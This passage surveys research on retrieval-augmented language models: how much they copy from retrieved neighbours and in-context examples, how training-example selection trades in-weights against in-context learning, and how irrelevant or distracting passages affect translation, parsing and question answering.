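In both tests, the datastore came from the model's own training text, so retrieval helped with material the model had already seen. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) tested several explanations and rejected, among others, the idea that retrieval helps only because averaging any two models improves predictions. In *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) ruled out the idea that the model's last layer can't express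 the better predictions. They found that the layer could produce outputs very close to the kNN-LM's.

They propose that ordinary training ties a fact too closely to the details around it. To test this, they created Macondo, a set of sentences about 500 invented villagers with one to five children each. The training sentences contain an irrelevant detail, as in "Ana Reyes, who plays the violin, is the parent of Tom" (an invented example in their format). The test sentences leave out the detail. A perfect model would divide its probability equally among the villager's children.

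GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell far short of this after training on Macondo. Retrieval from the same training sentences lowered its perplexity from 19.66 to 17.69 and also helped the larger Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 Turbo, tested without retrieval, had the same failure to generalize, so size alone didn't solve the problem for models of that period.

Macondo shows that retrieval can improve generalization, but it isn't strong evidence against copying. The test sentence and the stored sentence share the villager's full name and the words "is the parent of", and the answer is a name that can be copied from the stored sentence. Retrieval helps because the two sentences still match despite the missing detail. A datastore from another domain would contain no sentence about that villager, so the nearest match would contain the name of someone else's child.

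Chiang and colleagues also trained a small network on the datastore's entries to predict the next word. On Macondo, using this network instead of retrieval lowered perplexity to 10.76. On Wikipedia text, retrieval did better, with a perplexity of 16.92 compared with 18.68 for the network. The researchers say it remains unclear why the network generalizes better.

### Changing the overlap during training

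Norlund and colleagues suggested that a model learns to ignore uninformative neighbours and to copy neighbours that repeat the text. Neighbours that paraphrase the text fall between these extremes and might teach the model to use retrieved text more deeply. Two later studies changed the overlap between the neighbours and the text during training.

In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added RETRO's retrieval layers to a 345-million-parameter GPT model. They trained ten versions, each with a different limit on how many of a chunk's 64 tokens a retrieved neighbour could share. All ten received ordinary neighbours in the test.

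With limits up to 32 tokens, the models made almost no use of retrieval, and their perplexity stayed at 10 or above. With a limit of 38 or more, perplexity eventually fell to about 5.6. The models needed a good deal of shared wording in training before they began to use neighbours. This change resembles the abrupt appearance of induction heads, which also depends on the training conditions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts delay their appearance. It is unknown whether the same kind of circuit produces both changes.

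They then replaced part of the retrieved text with a paraphrase of the input. The models reached their best perplexity after about 3,000 training steps instead of 5,000, though it was slightly worse, at 6.1. Versions with high limits also learned faster, even though the paraphrases barely increased their overlap. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann conclude that the number of shared words is "clearly not the full story". More overlap never made their models worse, but they warn that too much could make a model depend on its neighbours and do badly when those are missing or different. They didn't test neighbours from another domain.

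Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, came closer to what Norlund and colleagues had proposed. They trained models to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text using a paraphrase that kept the meaning but changed most of the wording (the BLEU score between originals and paraphrases was only 13). They then removed the retrieval part and tested what the models had learned.

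The models trained with paraphrases had stored fewer facts. On one set of fill-in questions, they scored 15.8 out of 100 for ranking the right answer highly, compared with 32.1 for a model trained without retrieval. They had apparently taken the facts from the paraphrases instead of learning them, so they used retrieved text even though it was mostly worded differently. However, paraphrases often keep names and numbers, which a model can copy. When Samuel and colleagues left out names and numbers, the BLEU score between originals and paraphrases dropped to 7. But scores also fell from 20.3 to 14.9 on common-sense facts, which involve few names, so copied names probably don't explain the whole effect.

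A model like this would have less knowledge of its own to rely on if its datastore came from the wrong domain. Making retrieval unreliable during training reduced the problem: replacing the paraphrase with a random text a quarter of the time raised the score on the first set of questions from 15.8 to 23.4. Replacing it half the time gave a similar score, 23.2. Both scores were still well below that of the model trained without retrieval.

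## Fine-tuning with similar or random examples in the input

Engineers often fine-tune a language model to do one task well, which means training it further on data from that task. They can include retrieved examples in each training input to teach the model to use them. The examples they choose affect how the model later behaves when nothing in the datastore fits the input.

### Over-copying in semantic parsing

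Semantic parsing turns an ordinary sentence into a formal query that a computer can run. *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022) studies queries that combine familiar parts in new ways. A model given "Book a meeting with Jake" and "Who is Jake's supervisor?" should be able to handle "Book a meeting with Jake's supervisor", even if no stored query has that structure.

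They argue that fine-tuning with the most similar examples prevents this. In training, a similar example usually contains most of the right answer, so the model learns to copy large pieces of the example. It never learns to assemble a query from parts, and it fails when the test requires a new combination. They call this over-copying.

To test remedies, they fine-tuned the language model T5 with three stored queries in each input. They used two datasets. GeoQuery has 880 questions about US geography. The other dataset has requests about calendars and about who works for whom. Its test requests combine these two domains, but only 16 of its training requests do. The table gives the percentage of generated queries that exactly matched the correct query.

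| Examples in training | Examples in test | Geography, familiar structures | Geography, new structures | Combined domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.5 | 83.8 | 37.5 |
| Random | Random | 93.2 | 85.0 | 46.4 |
| Random | Most similar | 93.0 | 84.6 | 40.6 |
| Most similar | Most similar | 90.7 | 54.7 | 22.1 |
| Sharing single symbols | Covering the likely parts | 93.1 | 85.9 | 50.6 |

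The model trained with similar examples scored 29 points below the model without examples on new structures, but less than two points below it on familiar structures, where copying usually works.

The third row shows that training caused most of the loss. A model trained with random examples scored 84.6 when tested with the most similar ones, so similar examples weren't harmful in themselves. But it scored almost the same when tested with random ones, which suggests that it had learned to ignore the examples. Similar examples helped Codex, a larger model that Levy and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning. On a sample of the questions with new structures, it scored 78.0 with similar examples and 49.7 with random ones.

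At test time, their own method, in the last row, picks examples that together cover the parts the query will probably need. In training, it picks random examples that share only single symbols with the answer, such as the symbol for "state". Accuracy on new structures fell from 85.9 to 84.9 when training examples could share pieces of up to two symbols with the answer, and to 80.7 when there was no limit on the size of the pieces.

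This steady decline fits the over-copying explanation, but Levy and colleagues didn't measure how much the models copied. The model trained with similar examples might also have learned less about the query language, because it rarely had to produce a query without help.

### Following examples into a new domain

An earlier system shows why engineers want a model to follow its examples in the first place. Pasupat, Zhang and Guu (2021), in *Controllable Semantic Parsing via Retrieval Augmentation*, fine-tuned T5 to parse requests to a digital assistant, with five retrieved examples in each input. Instead of always using the top five in training, they sampled from the ranked list, giving the $j$-th item a probability proportional to

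$$p(1-p)^{j-1},\qquad p=0.5$$

The first draw picks the best match about half the time, the next best a quarter of the time, and so on. The aim was to teach the model when to ignore an example, and others later sampled matches in translation for the same reason. Accuracy on familiar domains rose only slightly, from 83.18 percent without examples to 84.21 percent with the top five in training and 84.67 percent with sampled ones.

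They then left one domain, such as music or alarms, out of the training data and added 100 examples from it to the datastore at test time. The queries in this domain had labels the model had never produced. To make the model copy labels, they replaced the labels in some of the training data with random numbers that changed from one input to the next, so memorizing them was useless.

| Training | New domain | Original domains |
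|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.65 | 82.73 |
| Examples with real labels | 39.15 | 84.07 |
| Half real labels, half numbers | 43.90 | 83.87 |
| Numbers only | 53.79 | 79.22 |

The model that could only copy labels did best in the new domain and worst in the original ones, where it scored below the model without examples. Here the datastore matched the new domain, so relying on examples helped.

Pasupat and colleagues also trained a version to follow its examples more closely whenever a special marker appeared beside them. Given the marker and an example about cooking chicken spaghetti, the model turned the request "call Nicholas and Natasha" into a recipe search with Nicholas and Natasha as ingredients. The marker raised accuracy from 89.26 to 93.02 percent when the examples had the same structure as the answer. With ordinary retrieved examples, it lowered accuracy from 83.91 to 80.58 percent,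 2.6 points below the model without examples.

### The copying effect in prompted models

Models can copy from examples without any fine-tuning. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) had two language models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, label product reviews as positive or negative. One example in the prompt was an exact copy of the test review, with either the right or the wrong label. GPT-J repeated the copy's label 90.8 percent of the time when the label was right and 73.9 percent when it was wrong. For the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94.2 and 81.7 percent.

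On this two-label task, GPT-J's accuracy was about 26 percent when the input included a copy of the test review with the wrong label, compared with 73.2 percent without any examples. Lyu and colleagues call this the copying effect and found that it depends on how similar the examples are to the test review. When the examples were random reviews, replacing their labels with random ones lowered GPT-J's accuracy only from 84.4 to 82.3 percent. When the examples were the reviews most similar to the test review, random labels lowered accuracy much more.

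Lyu and colleagues also tested a case closer to ordinary retrieval than an exact copy with a wrong label. They retrieved similar sentences from a large text collection and gave them random labels. GPT-J's accuracy on the product reviews fell to 62.1 percent, 11 points below its score without examples. On two sets of film reviews, a domain missing from the collection, the same method raised accuracy slightly, from 65.7 to 68.8 percent and from 66.3 to 67.8. Perhaps the retrieved sentences were too different from the film reviews for the model to copy their labels, but still showed it the format of the task. The lower starting scores also left more room for improvement.

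If similarity triggers copying, a mismatched example is most dangerous when it closely resembles the input, as the leaflet sentence about swallowing a tablet resembles the manual's sentence about restarting one. To reduce copying, Lyu and colleagues replaced each retrieved sentence with the one next to it in the original text, which tends to be on the same subject but less similar to the input. They also swapped the labels in the examples for synonyms, such as "good" for "great", so that the model couldn't repeat them. With both changes, accuracy on the product reviews rose to 80.1 percent.

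Examples can also reduce accuracy when all their labels are correct. In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, Rostami (2026) gave models that read both pictures and text a growing number of correctly labelled pictures. One small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, sorted photographs into four categories, and its accuracy fell from 94 percent without examples to 38 percent with 64. Several other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had similar drops. Training a small network added to the layers that combine pictures with text removed the problem, so the content of the examples was probably not the cause.

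### Random, similar and contrastive training examples

In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing training examples and tried to measure what models learn from each. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (two versions of Llama, one of Qwen and one of Mistral). The main task was translation from English into German, Lithuanian, Hindi and Tamil, with 50,000 training pairs for each language. They tested each model on general text and on a specialist domain (medicine, court documents or the Koran, depending on the language), which makes 32 combinations of model, language and test domain.

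Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to raise the probability of the correct output $y_*$ for each input $x_*$. Fine-tuning with examples does the same, but with a set $C$ of $k$ examples in the input:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_*,y_*)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{C\sim\text{Choose}(D,\,x_*)}\;\log P_\theta(y_*\mid C,x_*)$$

$D$ is the collection of training pairs, and "Choose" is the rule that selects examples from it. The usual rules are to pick examples at random or to retrieve the most similar ones. Malu and colleagues propose a mixture that they call contrastive. For each training input, it works as follows:

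1. Half the time, it draws all $k$ examples at random.
2. A quarter of the time, it retrieves the $k$ most similar examples.
3. In the remaining quarter, it draws one example with a probability proportional to its similarity to the input, and the others at random.
4. If the examples are all random or all similar, there is a one in ten chance that it replaces one of them with a paraphrase of the input, paired with the correct output.
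5. It shuffles the examples.

For "Restart the tablet after the update", the paraphrase might be "After the update, restart the tablet", with the same German translation. The model is therefore fine-tuned on some inputs where the examples are useless, some where they are useful, and some where it has to find the one useful example among several.

### Results at low, medium and high similarity

In the test, every model received five examples. These were all random, all similar to the input, or four random examples plus either the most similar stored example or a paraphrase of the input. Malu and colleagues then grouped the results by how similar the closest example was to the input.

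In almost all 32 configurations, the models trained with random examples translated about equally well however similar the examples were, because they had learned to ignore them. When a very similar example was available, they did worse than models that were fine-tuned without examples but given the same ones in the test. The models fine-tuned without examples, in turn, used very similar examples less well than the original models did before fine-tuning.

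The models trained with similar examples improved as similarity rose, but they were the worst of all the fine-tuned models when similarity was low. The contrastive models were among the best at every level of similarity, and they did better than the models trained with similar examples when a very close match was available.

At high similarity, many inputs contained a paraphrase paired with the reference translation, so a model could get a perfect score by copying the right example. These results therefore measure how well a model picks out that example, not how well it adapts one that is useful but can't simply be copied.

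Results were similar on two other tasks. For parsing requests in Spanish, German and French, training with similar examples reduced accuracy at low and medium similarity, and training with random ones reduced it at high similarity. In Text-to-SQL, where a model turns questions into database queries, contrastive training did best at every similarity level across eleven databases. But the models trained with similar examples did not do badly at low similarity. Malu and colleagues explain that the collection of training examples was small, so even the most similar examples were often little better than random. This exception supports their account, because the training inputs already contained a mixture of similar and near-random examples.

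A model can copy a stored translation in full instead of translating the sentence it is given. A Qwen model trained with similar examples had to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian. The five examples in its input were unrelated sentences about medicines, and it returned the stored translation of "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose" word for word. A Llama model had to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group into Tamil and returned a stored sentence about a fire in an Iraqi prison. The contrastive model translated the Study Group sentence but wrongly rendered the group as journalists.

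### Three probes

Low scores can't show whether the examples misled the model or the model had never learned to translate well without them. Malu and colleagues therefore devised three measures and tracked them during training.

The in-weights score compares the model's output with random examples, $\hat y_{\text{random}}$, to its output with none, $\hat y_{\text{none}}$:

$$\text{In-weights score}=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{sim}(\hat y_{\text{random}},\,\hat y_{\text{none}})\big]$$

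Here "sim" is the similarity of two outputs. If the model relies on its weights, random examples should make little difference and the score should be high.

The in-context score uses an input with one paraphrase, paired with the correct output, among random examples. It compares the model's output $\hat y$ with the output $y_j$ of every example and gives more weight to examples whose inputs $x_j$ resemble the test input:

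$$\text{In-context score}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{K(x_*,x_j)}{\sum_{i}K(x_*,x_i)}\;\text{sim}(\hat y,\,y_j)\right]$$

$K$ measures the similarity of two inputs. The score is high when the output resembles the one attached to the paraphrase.

The copy score uses the same examples but shuffles their outputs so that every pair is wrong. An invented case with three examples, for the input "Restart the tablet after the update", could look like this:

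| Example input | Output attached after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Close the window | Starten Sie das Tablet nach dem Update neu |
| After the update, restart the tablet | Speichern Sie die Datei |
| Save the file | Schließen Sie das Fenster |

A model that goes by the similarity of the inputs would choose the paraphrase and answer "Speichern Sie die Datei" ("Save the file"). That is a wrong translation, but it is what the examples imply. A model that copies without comparing inputs might return either of the other outputs. The copy score is the highest similarity between the model's output and any output not attached to the paraphrase, whose position is $i^*$:

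$$\text{Copy score}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i\neq i^*}\text{sim}(\hat y,\,y_i)\right]$$

With random examples in the input, the in-weights score rose during training and the in-context score steadily fell. With similar examples, the in-context score stayed level or rose, but the in-weights score was clearly lower than with the other methods and the copy score was somewhat higher. Contrastive training kept the in-context score high, and its in-weights score was only slightly below that of training with random examples.

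Both probes give ambiguous scores. A low in-weights score can mean that the model learned little or that random examples distracted it, and Malu and colleagues leave both possibilities open. A high copy score can mean that the model copied, or that it ignored the shuffled examples and translated correctly, because the correct translation is attached to one of the wrong inputs. But correct translation should inflate the copy scores of the models trained with random examples most, and those scores fell during training, so it can't explain why the models trained with similar examples scored higher.

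Malu and colleagues call the copy test a stress test because such shuffled pairs do not occur in training or in normal use. The scores show whether a model compares inputs before it copies, but they don't measure how often it would copy in practice.

### What the mixture teaches

In a further experiment that gives stronger evidence about the cause, Malu and colleagues added a paraphrase of every training input to the collection and again trained with the most similar examples. Every training input then came with a paraphrase and its correct translation, so the model never had to translate anything itself. It did well at high similarity, but its scores at low similarity dropped sharply.

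As one would expect, removing paraphrases from the contrastive mixture made the model worse at high similarity, and removing retrieved examples made it worse at medium similarity. How much contrast within a single input matters is less certain, because a simple mixture of inputs with only random examples and inputs with only similar ones did as well as the contrastive method without paraphrases. Malu and colleagues suggest that retrieved examples already vary in similarity, so the simple mixture also contains some of this contrast.

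Half of the contrastive inputs contain only random examples, apart from the occasional paraphrase, so copying often doesn't help. That may be why this mixture worked, while adding one irrelevant caption to each of SmallCap's training prompts did not.

However, the study varied the examples' similarity, not their domain. Even in the medical test, where the model had trained on parliamentary debates, the printed examples were medical sentences. Examples from another domain will often have low similarity, and in those cases the contrastive models should cope better than models trained only with similar examples. But a sentence from a leaflet can closely resemble one from a manual and still mislead the model. Contrastive training doesn't prepare a model for this, because the similar examples it trains with come from the task's own data, where their outputs usually fit.

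### How training data favours one skill over the other

Malu and colleagues build on a simpler experiment that changed only the training data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained a small transformer on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each input contained eight labeled pictures, followed by a picture for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorize the labels or look for the same character among the eight pictures.

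In some inputs, which Chan and colleagues call bursty, the character to be labelled appeared three times among the eight characters. In the others, the eight characters were random and usually didn't help. After training, they tested the two skills separately. To test in-context learning, they used unfamiliar characters with randomly assigned labels, so the answer was only in the input. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters that didn't appear among the eight, so the answer was only in the weights.

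Training on burstier inputs improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, since each character appeared less often and was harder to memorize. With longer training, some models moved from in-context to in-weights learning, much as the in-context score fell in the translation models trained with random examples.

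Bursty inputs correspond to similar examples, and the other inputs to random ones. This match is only approximate, because a character either appears among the eight examples or doesn't, while a stored sentence can be similar to any degree. Still, the experiment shows that the two skills can trade off even when only the training data changes.

Most of the models had only one of the skills. The exception came when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made the probability of the $x$-th most common character proportional to

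$$\frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=0$, all characters were equally common, and the model learned only from the examples in the input. With a high $\alpha$, a few characters dominated, and the model mostly memorized those. With $\alpha=1$, which is close to the distribution of words in many languages, it did both well, memorizing the ten most common characters and relying on the examples for the rest. The model could not label rare characters from memory at any value of $\alpha$. If language models divide their knowledge similarly, they would depend most on retrieved examples for rare terms, which a datastore from another domain is least likely to contain.

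### Instruction tuning reduces reliance on the input

Most language models in use have also gone through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on a wide range of requests and good answers. This can make a model rely too little on its input. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, gave models passages that contradicted well-known facts, such as one implying that the capital of France is Lyon, and measured the share of answers that came from the passage. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, this share rose from 30 to 60 percent early in instruction tuning and then fell to about 35 percent. Scores on standard tests kept improving long after the fall began.

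Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations for the fall on Alpaca, a common instruction dataset. The fall remained when they removed training examples about countries and capitals, so memorizing the facts in the test didn't alone explain it. It also remained when they kept only the roughly 30 percent of examples that came with a passage or other material. It almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of these examples whose answers the model could predict best without that material.

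Their explanation uses a one-layer transformer that reads three tokens, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The first is the context $c$, the second the subject $s$ and the third the relation $r$. The model's score for an answer $a$ is a weighted sum:

$$z_a=\alpha_c\,v_c(a)+\alpha_s\,v_s(a)+\alpha_r\,v_r(a)$$

Each $v(a)$ measures how much a token supports the answer, and each $\alpha$ is the attention that token receives. If the model hadn't learned a fact before fine-tuning, only the context supports the right answer. Examples with such facts have a high loss at first, so early training raises $\alpha_c$, the attention to the context. Once the model answers them correctly, most of the remaining loss comes from facts it had learned before fine-tuning. For those, the subject supports the answer more strongly than the context, so further training moves attention back to the subject.

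The proof covers only two training steps under simplifying assumptions. In the real Llama model, average attention to the context also rose and then fell, but Goyal and colleagues don't claim that this caused the change in the model's answers. The filtering experiment is better evidence because it removed the suspected cause and the effect nearly vanished.

This finding is in the opposite direction from Malu and colleagues' results but has a similar explanation. Training does little to make the model learn the task in its weights when the examples in the input nearly always contain the answer, or to make it use the input when the weights already contain the answer.

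An instruction-tuned model might therefore suffer less from a mismatched datastore, but Goyal and colleagues didn't test that. Their model was supposed to follow passages that contradicted its knowledge, whereas a model translating a manual should ignore a leaflet in its input.

Restoring the balance is difficult. Goyal and colleagues added training passages with deliberately altered facts, equal to 10 percent of the Alpaca data. The model then followed altered biographies more often, but it got no better at following instructions to give famous sayings an unusual ending. Its accuracy on SQuAD, a test of ordinary reading comprehension, fell from 76 to 62 percent.

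In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found that instruction tuning can weaken a model's ability to use information in its input. Few requests in the three instruction datasets they examined depended on such information. They marked those requests during training, which improved results on tasks that require such information.

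## Question answering with passages that do not bear on the question

Most of the systems described so far were trained with retrieved items, which could explain why they followed bad ones. A large language model that answers questions often has no such training. It receives a few passages in its prompt, from whatever collection the operator has connected, and these passages are evidence to read rather than outputs to copy. Both differences might make it easier for the model to disregard an irrelevant passage, such as one about pills when someone asks about a tablet computer. Recent models do this fairly well, but a passage that looks like an answer to the question can still mislead them.

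### Random passages and Llama 2

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) proposed that relevant passages should improve a model's answers and irrelevant ones should not make them worse. They tested the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model, on five sets of questions. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, which mostly need a single fact. 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle need several facts in a row, such as who someone's father was and where he died. StrategyQA and Fermi also need several facts, but the questions don't state which ones. For example, StrategyQA asks whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a rhinoceros.

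The retriever was Google search, limited to Wikipedia. The model received either the top result, the lowest-ranked result (about ninth on average) or a random passage, which was the top result for a different question. For questions with several steps, the model wrote its own intermediate questions and received a new passage for each.

| Questions | No passage | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage | Random passage, after prompt examples with top results |
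|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 | 30.2 | 28.2 | 17.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 13.7 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 68.0 | 41.4 | 39.5 | 24.7 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 58.4 | 53.4 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 27.4 | 24.0 | 22.1 | 17.2 |

Random passages lowered every score, by 1.4 to 7.9 points. Even the top-ranked passage lowered the score on StrategyQA, perhaps because Wikipedia doesn't cover the topics of some questions, such as lifting a rhinoceros.

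Every prompt began with a few worked examples. The last column differs from the others only in that each example came with the top search result for its question, while the examples for the other columns had no passages. Adding these search results nearly tripled the average harm from random passages, from 5.4 to 15.2 points, and lowered the scores with good passages by 2.7 points on average.

Yoran and colleagues conclude that the examples taught the model to overuse its passages. Hoang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the harm in translation, but their system learned to do this over a training run, while Llama 2 learned it from four to six examples without any change to its weights. The harm was 9.9 points when the examples contained low-ranked results instead, which fits this explanation. A mixture of top and low-ranked results should then have caused an amount of harm clearly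 between the two, but it caused almost as much as top results alone (14.0 points). Some of the harm may come from the longer prompts.

Copying accounts for only part of the errors. Asked who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*, the model answered correctly without a passage but wrongly when given one about an actor named Jason who had played someone else. Among the Natural Questions errors that appeared only with a poor passage, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77 percent of the time with low-ranked results, but only 37 percent of the time with random ones. Random passages could also disrupt the model's reasoning. In one analysis of 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model reached no answer within five steps in 37 percent of cases with random passages, usually because it got stuck in a loop, compared with 0.4 percent with top results.

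A larger model didn't solve the problem. On Natural Questions, random passages lowered the score of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters from 38.4 to 33.6, a larger drop than the smaller model had.

### A filter, and training on mixed passages

The paper's first remedy doesn't require training the language model. The system answers each question twice, first with the passage and then without it. A small separate model then judges whether the passage entails the first answer, meaning that the answer must be true if the passage is. If it doesn't, the system uses the answer it gave without the passage.

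With this filter, random passages did no harm on any of the five datasets. But the filter also rejected many useful passages. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it cut the gain from top results from 24 points to 8. Yoran and colleagues examined 25 cases per dataset in which retrieval had corrected the answer but the filter had found little support for it. In about half, the filter was wrong. In some of the others, the model had apparently combined the passage with its own knowledge, so the passage alone didn't entail the answer.

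Their other remedy is to fine-tune the model on at most about 1,000 questions per dataset. Each training input contains a top result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability. On Natural Questions, the resulting model scored 33.8 with random passages, almost the same as the 34.1 scored by a model trained and tested without passages. A version trained only with top results scored 31.4 with random passages. With top results, the mixed version scored only slightly lower than that version, 45.7 compared with 46.3. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, random passages lowered the mixed version's score by 0.6 points, compared with 4.7 for the version trained only with top results.

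Yoran and colleagues' training worked better than the sampled training used for SmallCap and for Hoang and colleagues' translation system, probably because a third of its passages were random. The other two systems trained only on samples from the best matches.

The protection partly carried over to new kinds of questions. After training on StrategyQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model scored 43.6 on Bamboogle with random passages. A model trained without retrieval scored 40.8, and the original model scored 47.4 by prompting alone. On Fermi, random passages lowered the score from 29.3 to 27.6. Both sets are small: Bamboogle has 120 questions and Fermi has 286. All the passages still came from Wikipedia, so the test covers new tasks but not a datastore from another domain.

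A later test suggests that the benefit of this kind of training can depend on the format of the prompt. In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the model published by Yoran and colleagues on lists of passages from a different retriever. It averaged 56.1 percent over seven question sets, against 59.9 for a Llama 2 model without that training. Even on Natural Questions, which was part of its training data, it scored almost eight points below the Llama 2 model. It had been trained with one passage per question, so the longer lists may explain its lower scores better than a weakness to irrelevant text does.

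### How often retrieval makes an answer worse

An average can rise while many individual answers get worse. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared answers question by question, using 1,500 questions and 11 models. They defined three measures:

- The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it.
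- Retrieval size robustness measures how often adding more passages leaves the answer at least as good as it was with fewer.
- Retrieval order robustness measures how little the quality of the answer changes when the same passages appear in a different order.

The no-degradation rate comes closest to over-reliance. If $s_i^{\text{with}}$ and $s_i^{\text{without}}$ are the scores of the two answers in case $i$, and $N$ is the number of cases, then

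$$\text{no-degradation rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[s_i^{\text{with}}\ge s_i^{\text{without}}\right]$$

The models generally scored above 80 percent, so retrieval rarely made an answer worse, but it did so often enough to cancel part of the benefit. It worsened larger models' answers more often because those models could answer more questions correctly without retrieval.

A high no-degradation rate, the share of questions on which retrieval does not make the answer worse, can mean either that bad passages rarely mislead a model or that the model had few correct answers without retrieval. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and a weak model answers 15 of 100 questions correctly without retrieval. Even if bad passages ruin all 15, its rate is 85 percent. A strong model with 90 correct answers reaches the same rate if it loses 15 of them. The rate also does not count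 improvements, so a model with a rate of 85 percent may still answer many more questions correctly with retrieval than without it.

Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, found a similar mixture with five Wikipedia passages per question. They scored each answer by its similarity to the correct one, $Q$, and took the logarithm of the ratio:

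$$\log\frac{Q_{\text{with}}+\epsilon}{Q_{\text{without}}+\epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For Falcon 3, a model with 10 billion parameters, the average was positive on all three question sets. But on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several pages, more than 30 percent of the values were negative. A drop in similarity from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a negative value, and a change of wording can cause one, so this figure doesn't mean that retrieval made 30 percent of the answers wrong.

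Statistics about the words in a question were almost useless for predicting whether it would benefit from retrieval, with correlations near zero. A model given the question, the passages and both answers did much better, with correlations of up to 0.89. Whether a passage helps depends on what the language model has already learned, which can't be determined from the question alone. Using retrieval only for the questions predicted to benefit gave better answers than using it for every question.

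### Models told to answer only from the context

Many operators tell the model to use only the retrieved passages, so that readers can trace each answer to a document. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how much this instruction can matter. The test used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 37 distinct questions about well-known facts, with some repeated to give 147 runs per condition.

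The model answered 83.7 percent of the 147 questions correctly without any passages and 77.6 percent with three retrieved passages. With three true passages on other subjects, it answered none correctly and replied every time that it didn't have enough information.

By the usual definition, this is a harm of 83.7 points. But the prompt with passages instructed the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to reply "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient, while the prompt without passages instructed it to use its own knowledge. The model followed both prompts exactly, so the result is evidence that it follows instructions, not that it habitually trusts passages.

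Keeping the off-topic passages but letting the model use its own knowledge would separate the effect of the passages from that of the instruction to abstain. If the model still abstained or answered wrongly, the instruction couldn't be the reason. Fasolino didn't test this. Yoran and colleagues' experiments provide some of the missing evidence, because Llama 2 often gave wrong answers or got stuck in loops, which an instruction to abstain wouldn't cause.

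Whether abstention is a fault depends on what the operator wants. A medical service may prefer abstention to an answer from memory that nobody can check. Abstention also makes the mismatch visible, whereas a translation system that writes *Tablette* gives no sign of a problem. The drawback is that the model fails to give answers it could produce without retrieval. For example, it correctly answered that the American football player Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers when it had no passages, but replied that it lacked the information when the retrieved passages did not bear on the question.

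In the main experiment, Fasolino altered names, numbers or statements in the retrieved passages. Of the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passages, it failed on 36 percent after one passage was altered, 54 percent after two and 72 percent after three. However, it repeated a planted falsehood in only 11 to 24 percent of runs with altered passages. In many of the failures the model abstained, and it abstained more often as more passages were altered. A low score with bad passages can therefore result from abstaining as well as from repeating false information.

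### Why near-misses distract more than random text

Instructions to abstain work less reliably when a passage seems to answer the question. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, used this to measure how misleading a passage is. They give a model a question $q$ and an irrelevant passage $p$, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

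$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

The effect is one minus the probability that the model abstains, so it is 0.9 if the model abstains with a probability of 0.1. A model that ignored both the passage and the instruction and answered from memory would also get a high value. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the measure mainly to compare passages for the same question.

Passages with a stronger distracting effect also caused more errors when the prompt included a passage with the right answer. Adding a passage with an effect below 0.2 lowered the accuracy of seven open models by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while adding one with an effect above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. With the more distracting passages, the largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent. The same passages tended to distract different models, so the cause lies largely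 in the passages.

Better retrieval can make irrelevant passages more distracting. Among irrelevant passages, those the retriever ranked highest were the most distracting. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results by reading each passage together with the question, made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting. A strong retriever filters out passages that are obviously off topic, so the irrelevant ones it still returns are those that resemble an answer, and the generator relies on the same resemblance.

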